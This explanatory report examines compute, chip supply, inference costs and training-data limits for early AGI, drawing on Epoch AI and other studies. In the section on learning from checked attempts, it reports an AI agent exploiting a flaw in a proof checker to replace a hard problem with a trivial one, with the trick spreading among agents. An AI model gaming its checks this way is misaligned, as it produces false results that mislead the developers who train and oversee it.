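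Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not have found them in small experiments alone. But models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains this more easily, and it may also explain much of what researchers have labelled algorithmic progress.

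### The record of training runs

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the largest runs grew at least 170-fold in about three years.

The best models did not always come from the largest runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

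GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, whereas OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much for each new generation as for the one before. This happened because OpenAI shifted its focus towards reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

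Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. OpenAI could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same overall performance. It could have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, while competitors were releasing better programming models.

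This saving was temporary. One estimate is that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1 percent of the pre-training budget, it equals that budget after eight months, and any further growth takes as much compute as growth in pre-training used to. Reinforcement learning also uses compute on attempts that teach the model nothing, because writing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, before the roughly 6 more needed to learn from it. Epoch AI therefore expected the next main GPT model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

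As of late 2026, there was no known public estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra or the other closed frontier models released that year. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed from the chips' memory that Claude Mythos might have 800 billion active parameters. Even if that is right, training would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter and about 4 × 10²⁶ at 100, so the parameter count alone isn't enough to tell whether training exceeded California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

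A final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. The chip in the earlier example, with 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, is roughly an H100. If all 1.7 million could work on one run, they would finish the example run in about two and a half hours and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days.

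About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between training a larger model, running more experiments to find better methods, and serving more customers.

### Where the chip supply pinches

A developer with enough money still has to find someone to make the chips. An AI chip combines parts from different factories, and a shortage at any stage limits the whole supply:

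- **Fabrication.** Nvidia and Google design their own AI chips but rely mainly on one company, TSMC of Taiwan, to make the processors. AI chips compete with phone and computer processors for its most advanced production lines.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** Ordinary memory is too slow to keep an AI processor busy. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips on top of one another and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and each gigabyte takes up more factory capacity than ordinary memory does.
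- **Advanced packaging.** The processor and the memory stacks have to sit within millimetres of each other, joined by wiring too fine for a normal circuit board. TSMC does much of this work too, on separate production lines.

Suppose that in one year the industry can make 12 million processors, supply memory for 10 million and package 8 million. It can then deliver 8 million AI chips. A new processor factory would not increase that number, and expanding packaging by 50 percent would increase it by only 25 percent, because there is only enough memory for 10 million chips. Expanding any stage is slow because it requires building and equipping new production lines.

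Memory also affects how large a model developers can train. The example model takes up 200 gigabytes when it runs. Training it typically takes about eight times as much, or 1.6 terabytes, because the software also stores the latest nudges to the model's parameters and running averages of earlier ones. At 192 gigabytes per chip, storing all this takes at least nine chips. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need more than 800.

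Developers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that compute was scarce. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic and Google rented capacity from SpaceX, whose own AI laboratory competes with them. But neither fact shows whether processors, memory or packaging was in shortest supply, and a shortage of finished data centres could also explain both.

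A shortage also means that each dollar buys less compute than it otherwise would. If memory makers can't expand quickly, higher demand mostly raises their prices. A developer who spends 2.5 times as much on chips that cost 25 percent more gets only twice as many. Forecasts that multiply growth in spending by the usual improvement in computation per dollar will then be too high, at least until new factories open.

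## Compute for running: how many copies, and at what price

Running a trained model takes chips, which come from the same few factories as the chips used to train it. A system can therefore outperform most experts while there are too few chips to run it for most of the people who want to use it. The size of the shortage depends mainly on how much computation each job takes.

### From chips to copies

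Writing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. The number of copies that a fleet of chips can run at once is therefore

copies = (fleet FLOP per second × utilisation) / (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy).

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is usually lower in inference than in training because the chips spend more of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

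As an illustration, take 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 10 percent, and a model with 500 billion active parameters:

1. The fleet does 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 = 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second.
2. Each token takes 2 × 500 billion = 10¹² FLOP.
3. The fleet therefore writes 10 million tokens per second.
4. At 50 tokens per second each, that is enough for 200,000 copies.

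If the model solves the hardest problems only when the operator runs 100 attempts in parallel and keeps the best, the same 200,000 copies can work on only 2,000 of these problems at once. Reading takes computation too. If each copy reads nine tokens of documents for every token it writes, and reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, the fleet can run only 20,000 copies.

The developer of an early AGI will probably be able to run many copies of it if one copy is enough for a job, because training needs so many chips. The 10,000 chips in the earlier training example could run about 100,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, even at 10 percent utilisation. Copies would be scarce if the system reached human level only with very long reasoning or many attempts per problem.

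### From copies to workers

The number of copies doesn't show how many people they could replace, because a copy runs day and night and may need far more tokens than a person for some jobs and far fewer for others. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tries to convert copies of GPT-5 into an equivalent number of human workers, as of autumn 2025.

OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent, which gave roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It also assumed that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day at that level of compute. A separate estimate, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, came to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

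The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate GPT-5's output equalled that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A day's work would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI's overall median estimate, which covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

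An older method compares chips with brains. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's inference chips matched about 100,000 people, one-seventieth of Epoch AI's median. Nobody knows the brain's speed to within a factor of ten.

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed uses token prices and the cost of running a chip to estimate that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's installed chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s. At that rate, they could do the work of 8 million experts at any moment, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide.

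Epoch AI's and Milkweed's estimates agree fairly closely, given how rough both methods are. Each hour on a chip yields about five hours of work by Epoch AI's figures and two by Milkweed's. The gap is wider in workers per chip, where Epoch AI estimates 15 and Milkweed two, because Epoch AI's workers put in only eight hours a day while the chips run for 24.

Forecasts for later years depend on how much more efficient models become. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies with 6 percent of its compute, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the chips and data centres now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though this doesn't establish whether the agents could do the workers' jobs.

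### What extra inference compute buys

An operator can buy better answers with longer reasoning or more attempts, but the gains diminish.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others, and software can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 10 percent for 10 attempts, 63 percent for 100 and 87 percent for 200, so the second hundred attempts add far less than the first. A problem with a 0.1 percent chance per attempt needs about ten times as many attempts for the same odds, and more attempts do not help if the chance is zero.

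Most tests contain problems of widely varying difficulty, so each tenfold increase in attempts lets a model solve another group of them. This would explain the logarithmic gains on programming problems mentioned earlier. Extra attempts can become very expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

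### Sixty-eight open problems

A test from September 2026 shows what extra compute achieved in mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Nobody had solved any of them as of August 2026. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each made one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check proofs.

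GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five problems for over $220,000. The three additional solutions therefore cost about $67,000 each.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
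| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| all others | 0 of 172 | none |

The successful attempts cost less than $5,400 in total. Nearly all of the money went to failed attempts, because nobody could tell beforehand which problems Astra would solve. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might never have produced them.

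More attempts of the same kind would probably have solved few additional problems. If Astra had a one-in-three chance per attempt on ten of the unsolved problems, it would almost certainly have solved at least one of them in the attempts it made. Epoch AI warns that the budgets and the software around the model varied between attempts, so the results are poorly suited to fitting a curve of problems solved against spending.

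The test may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a proof but use up its budget before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. So two months after $220,000 of Astra's attempts had failed on these problems, another effort could solve some of them. We can't tell from the count alone whether a better model or more compute made the difference. In their paper on the test, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) complain that developers announce their successes in AI mathematics but often leave out the failures and costs, which makes the solutions "a numerator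 without a denominator".

### Falling prices and rising bills

Work that needs a very expensive system today may need only a cheap one in a few years. Published estimates of how fast prices fall differ greatly, partly because researchers hold different things constant.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | performance on benchmark tasks | since 2023 | 13 |
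| Gundlach and colleagues | score on one benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | score on one benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 3 |
| Zhu | capability, across the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, existing models only | the model itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price for those tokens. They measured how the cost of a given score changed over time among the best-value models. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For competition mathematics, the factor was about 12. For programming, they had so few models that the data were consistent with no fall.

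To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition leaves little room for profit on those. After dividing out hardware improvements, they were left with a factor of about 3. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight in his own figure for efficiency progress, more than he gives any measure based on training.

Using 21,024 list prices and a capability score for each model, Zhu (2026) estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Prices fell mostly because new models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, offered more capability for similar money. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, and the price at a given capability did not fall from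 January to July 2026.

Zhu's slower rate comes partly from averaging over the whole market instead of tracking the lowest prices. But even the cheapest of his more capable models fell in price by a factor of only about 2.3 a year. The later period he studied probably explains some of the remaining gap. His estimate also depends on how capability is measured. Six of the benchmarks he used to link old and new models showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Excluding them barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price decline from 40 to 29 percent a year.

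A price per token can also mislead, because newer models often use more tokens per job. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen. However, his data on that question are weak, because they rely on a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses and leave out most of the models behind Epoch AI's estimate.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it grows by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even while prices fall. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the bill is ten times as high. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the scores of the best-value models on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

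### Whether the burden lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this rise in cost has changed the economics of AI. In his view, reinforcement learning has improved models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every job the model does. If reinforcement learning adds 1 percent to the cost of training a model and makes its answers 30 times as long, the same hardware can handle only a thirtieth as many requests.

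Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this. It agrees that where a model can solve a task at all, more inference compute is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely because models learn to use longer outputs. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an ability that looks prohibitively expensive when it first appears may not stay that way. Epoch AI adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

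How long a job stays too expensive depends on how fast prices fall. A job that costs 30 times too much becomes affordable after about a year and a half if the price falls tenfold a year. If the price falls by a factor of 4 a year, it takes two and a half years, and at Zhu's factor of 1.7 it takes between six and seven. Ord's concern is therefore strongest for the first years of a new ability, which is when early AGI would appear.

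Bills can also rise because models take on longer jobs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Epoch AI's earlier figures for GPT-5 are similar, at $1 to $10 for an hour's debugging that would cost $50 to $100 from an engineer. An employer would also have to pay for checking the results and redoing failed jobs.

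A price of $67,000 per additional Erdős problem solved might still be reasonable for important mathematics, but few other jobs would justify it. Redwood Research's average is a better guide to routine software work, while Ord's argument applies better to tasks at the edge of what models can do.

### From a billion dollars to a thousand

Genewein and colleagues project how far the cost of today's AI work could fall. They leave out growth in spending, combine the yearly gains from hardware and algorithms, and round the result down to a factor of 4. A workload that costs $1 billion in computation today would then cost

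- $1 billion / 4⁶ = about $244,000 after six years
- $1 billion / 4⁸ = about $15,000 after eight years
- $1 billion / 4¹⁰ = about $950 after ten years.

At that rate, almost anyone could eventually afford the kind of run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts for OpenAI in 2026. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialization, where mental work that AI can already do becomes a cheap, standard commodity. This would happen even if the best models stopped improving.

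Over ten years, small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in cost. The 90 percent interval for the algorithmic gain on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. With the same hardware trend, the workload would cost about $230,000 after ten years at the lower end and 9 cents at the upper end. The estimate also rests on only 19 months of prices, so extending it over a decade is very uncertain.

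The cost may fall more slowly as the workload ages. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, but the price of the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Developers may find the largest savings soon after an ability appears and then have little left to cut. If the cost fell by a factor of four a year for three years and by a factor of 1.7 a year after that, the billion-dollar workload would still cost about $380,000 after ten years.

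Cheaper computation also doesn't guarantee a lower price. If buyers compete for too few chips, chip owners can keep much of the saving. Genewein and colleagues note that laboratories might use most of the new compute for AI research, or that much useful work might need larger and more expensive models. Cyber-defence is an example of such work, because a defender with last year's model may face an attacker with this year's. The projection would then still hold for the old workload but would be a poor guide to what people pay for AI.

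If the gains do arrive, early AGI would not stay scarce for long. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year. If efficiency also tripled each year, the number of copies of a given quality would grow about sevenfold a year. A fleet that grew as fast as the world's total could go from working on 2,000 hard problems at once to about 95,000 in two years, provided its owner did not switch to a larger model.

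### Sharing out too few chips

When a laboratory has too few chips to serve its customers, it can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, let answers slow down, or send easy questions to a smaller model. It can also keep its best model for its own research.

Evidence of such rationing in 2026 is mostly indirect. Epoch AI reported in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures show that chips were scarce and developers were rushing to expand, but not that either company turned customers away because it lacked chips. Zhu's price index was flat in the first half of 2026, which could reflect a shortage or, equally, a few months without an important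 new cheap model. Restricted access to a model isn't proof either, because laboratories also hold models back for safety reasons.

The world may also have enough chips to run the leading laboratories' models even when those laboratories are short of them. According to Epoch AI, smaller developers use many of the other chips, as do companies that run downloadable models, generate video or recommend products. For a while, the leading laboratories can relieve their shortage by outbidding these users.

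## Data: what a system can learn from, and how fast more can be made

A laboratory that buys more chips also needs more text to train on, and new text is much harder to buy. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of text on the web at about 3 percent a year, while the compute that developers use for pre-training has grown fourfold a year. A developer who follows Hoffmann and colleagues and divides extra compute equally between parameters and text needs twice as much text for four times the compute. On these figures, demand for text doubles every year while the supply hardly grows.

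### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public human-written text exists, and revised their estimate in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This makes roughly 440 trillion tokens, though the median is 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each number.
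3. Between 10 and 40 percent of this text is good enough to train on.
4. Developers can use good text more than once, which makes it worth three to five times as much.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* summarizes the revised estimate, which is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest known datasets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would reach 332 trillion in four years, which is about the whole stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected developers to run out between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. It would happen about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

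The forecast was on course in 2025. The trend gives 36 trillion tokens a year after Meta's Llama 3, which used 15 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028*, a blog post from spring 2025, lists 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. For 2026 the trend gives about 86 trillion, which is hard to check because the developers of many leading models don't report the size of their datasets. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes repeating training data as now standard practice, which suggests that good text is already scarce.

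But the forecast assumed that developers would keep spending their growing compute on human text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks, have started to use as much compute as pre-training, or more. Developers may therefore not use up the stock of human text on schedule, because they have found other things to train on.

More human text exists, but developers can't easily get it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each contain about a quadrillion tokens, which would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half. Using them would gravely violate users' privacy. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That sum is no longer unrealistic compared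 with what cloud companies spend on data centres, but few people have enough useful things to write to fill eight hours every day.

### How often a model can reread the same text

The cheapest way to get more tokens is to use the same ones again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* compared two training runs of a model with 8.7 billion parameters. One run went through 178 billion different tokens once, and the other went through 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher. The paper's formula for the value of repeated text is

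D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of different tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would help as much. R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and the fit gave about 15. A developer with 10 trillion tokens would then get the following:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
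| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 149 trillion |

No number of passes over the text makes it more useful than 160 trillion fresh tokens. The same paper found that mixing in computer code helped about as much as doubling the text, even on tests in ordinary language.

A model that sees the same pages too often memorises them and gets worse at predicting new ones, which is known as overfitting. This formula leaves out overfitting, so it predicts that an extra pass always helps at least a little. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) directly compared many runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when the run used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten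 passes when it used 300. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, repetition left the model worse than a single pass over the same text.

They also calculated the best use of a fixed supply of text. With 500 million different tokens, the lowest loss came from training a model of 164 million parameters on the full set about five times. Any further compute made the predictions worse, whether it went into a larger model or more passes. These models are tiny, so the results are not a reliable guide to the best number of passes over 10 trillion tokens, but they show how a shortage of text can make extra chips useless for pre-training.

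A better training method moves this limit. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. To discourage memorisation, they used weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much text to do as well. The finished system needn't take much compute to run, since they could train one small model to imitate eight and keep 83 percent of the gain from averaging. If this saving in text holds for large models, as they predict, it equals a little less than two years of growth in datasets at the old rate.

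### Why sparse models want more text

Many current models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, so only some of the parameters are active. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that for a fixed amount of training compute, the best sparse models have more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Each token then takes less compute, so the same total covers the additional tokens these models need.

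*Slowdown After 2028* works out what this means for the supply of text. It reads from the paper's charts that a model using one in eight of its experts wants about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary, dense model, and one using one in 32 wants about six times as many. If 40 tokens per parameter is best for a dense model, as Meta found for Llama 3, the second kind of sparse model wants 240. With C = 6 × N × D, the best amounts of text are:

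| Training compute | Dense, 40 tokens per parameter | Sparse, 240 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 26 trillion tokens | 63 trillion tokens |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 163 trillion tokens | 400 trillion tokens |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 577 trillion tokens | 1,400 trillion tokens |

The post suggests repeating a dataset of about 40 trillion tokens five times, which would give the middle run half the ideal amount of data for a sparse model. But Jha and colleagues later found that repetition harms sparse models more than dense ones. Among models with 80 million active parameters, repeating the data up to eight times did little harm to dense ones, while the harm to sparse ones began at four. At 32 repetitions, sparse models had lost their advantage and did worse than dense ones. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those that are idle for most tokens. Randomly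 switching off parts of the network during training helped a great deal, but no remedy worked as well as fresh text.

A developer short of text may therefore do better with a denser model, even though it uses more compute per token. The middle run in the table would need 163 trillion tokens, about four passes over 40 trillion. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives similar advice for a different reason. Extra experts help a model memorise, but its reasoning gets worse when it is trained on too few tokens per parameter.

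### How little text a person needs

Someone who hears or reads 15,000 words a day takes in about 100 million words by the age of 18. A leading model trains on more than 10 trillion tokens, or about 8 trillion words, which is 80,000 times as much. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens is 320,000 times as much.

The comparison is unfair to the model. A child also sees, touches and moves things, starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and can ask questions when confused, which a model in pre-training can't do. A model also learns far more facts than any person, across many languages and every profession, and some of its text is needed for that breadth. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so sight can't explain the whole gap. If all these differences together accounted for a factor of a thousand, a factor of 80 would remain.

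Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, about as much text as a person gets. They estimate that even an unlimited number of their 300-million-parameter models, averaged together, would have a loss of 3.27. This is equivalent to choosing among 26 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the large models discussed earlier. The comparison is rough because the test texts were different, but better tuning alone clearly isn't enough for a model trained on this much text to match an educated adult.

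There is probably a lot of room for improvement, since human brains learn from much less text, but nobody knows how to make a machine do the same. A tenfold gain in data efficiency would make 40 trillion tokens as useful as 400 trillion are now. It would matter even more for subjects on which little text exists. For example, a new engineer can learn the quirks of one factory's machines from a manual and a few weeks with a colleague, even though the web may contain nothing about them.

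### Training on text that models wrote

Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, as many as in a very large training dataset.

Training on such text can go badly wrong. Ilia Shumailov and others showed that when each generation of a model learns only from the previous one's output, the text becomes more and more uniform and unrealistic. This happens because rare things tend to drop out of the text. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor to learn from. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the bird, in which case neither the successor nor any later model learns about it.

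Matthias Gerstgrasser and others replied that this collapse happens because each generation's text replaces the last. If developers add the new text to the original human text instead, the sentences about the bird remain and the models don't collapse. This is also closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete the old web text. The reply seems to answer the worst fears about synthetic text.

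A model learns nothing new from copying its own average output, so generated text is useful for training only if it is better than what the model would normally write. Genewein and colleagues describe how extra computation can produce such text. The model reasons for a long time or tries many answers, the developer keeps the best ones, and the next model learns to produce them directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. It used search to find better moves than its network suggested, trained the network on those moves, and searched again with the improved network. The method requires a way to tell which answers are better.

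### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning uses such checks directly. Training a model to write programs, for example, goes like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as a program with a fault and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass.
2. It makes an attempt, which may include reading files, running the program and writing thousands of tokens of notes.
3. Software runs the tests and returns a result, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
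4. The training software adjusts the parameters so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

A developer can train a system without human solutions if it has tasks and a reliable way to check the answers. Software can check programs and proofs cheaply and around the clock, but it may take years to find out whether a piece of medical advice was right.

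A pass or a failure gives at most one bit of information, and only when both are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. GPT-5 used 100,000 tokens or more on work that would take a person an hour, so a whole attempt of that length may return less than one bit. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token. Its uncertainty is typically equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely tokens, so each correction gives about 2.8 bits, or 280,000 bits for text of the same length. Most of those bits concern wording that no user cares about, while a pass or a failure shows whether the job got done. Developers can also give marks for partial success. Still, learning from long tasks takes a lot of compute, and it takes more as models take on longer ones.

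The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Suppose the software compares 16 attempts at the same problem, and each has a 1 percent chance of success. All 16 will fail 85 percent of the time, leaving no success to learn from. If the model always succeeds, there is nothing to learn either. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

They also need checks a model can't cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to warn the organisers. If developers had used those results for training, the models would have learned to cheat.

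In spring 2025 it was unclear whether reinforcement learning gave models new abilities. *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments in which trained models solved more problems than their untrained versions in the first few attempts, but fewer when given enough attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the test). The training seemed to make models more reliable at choosing good answers they could already produce. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems make it harder to believe that there is a low ceiling on what this training can add, but they don't settle the question, because Astra may also have started from a much better model.

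### Results that arrive in real time

A developer with more chips can run more tests on programs, but a clinical trial that measures survival after five years still takes five years. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments have to wait for chemicals to react and heavy objects to move, and that no simulation can predict new organisms or the weather accurately enough over long periods. The table gives rough times for some kinds of feedback.

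| Source of the result | Time to a result | Results in a row per year |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a small program | 10 seconds | 3 million |
| Overnight culture of bacteria | 1 day | 365 |
| A company's quarterly accounts | 3 months | 4 |
| Grain harvest | 1 year | 1 |
| Five-year survival of patients | 5 years | 0.2 |

The difference between bandwidth and latency also applies to collecting data. A plant breeder with 1,000 fields can compare 1,000 varieties in one season, but she can't cross the best ones, grow their offspring and cross those again in that time. Extra fields help only when the experiments don't depend on one another's results. Markets are even harder to learn from this way, because nobody can run many copies of next year's economy at once.

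AI can still save time by choosing better experiments, so that researchers need fewer of them, and by removing the delay between them. If a project consists of two years of thinking and three years of waiting for results, a system that thinks 100 times as fast finishes it in just over three years instead of five. To finish much sooner than that, the system would have to skip some of the waiting.

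These differences in feedback probably explain much of the jaggedness of current systems, and more of it than the amount of human text does. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical text and medical data among the especially scarce kinds of data. Developers have been able to make up for the shortage in mathematics and programming with problems that software can check. Medicine has exam questions with known answers, but no program can tell within seconds whether a treatment will work. Early AGI will therefore probably be furthest ahead of people in fields with quick, reliable checks, and it may be weakest in fields where human experts also learn slowly from few cases.

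Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it. Early AGI has less need to do so, because it only has to match a typical person, who learned most of what they know from other people.

### The abstraction barrier

Some researchers doubt that more data of the present kind would be enough, even in principle. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models may be able to recombine these concepts very quickly but unable to form fundamentally new ones. In a thought experiment, a modern model trains on as many tokens as today, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think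 the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

That seems right, but it proves little about machines, because a brilliant scholar locked in a library in 1650 wouldn't have arrived at general relativity either. People got there through more than two centuries of measurements, with instruments that nobody had in 1650. The thought experiment shows that text without observations is not enough, which is again the problem of real-time experiments. To show that machines have a special weakness, we would have to give the model the later measurements too and see it fail.

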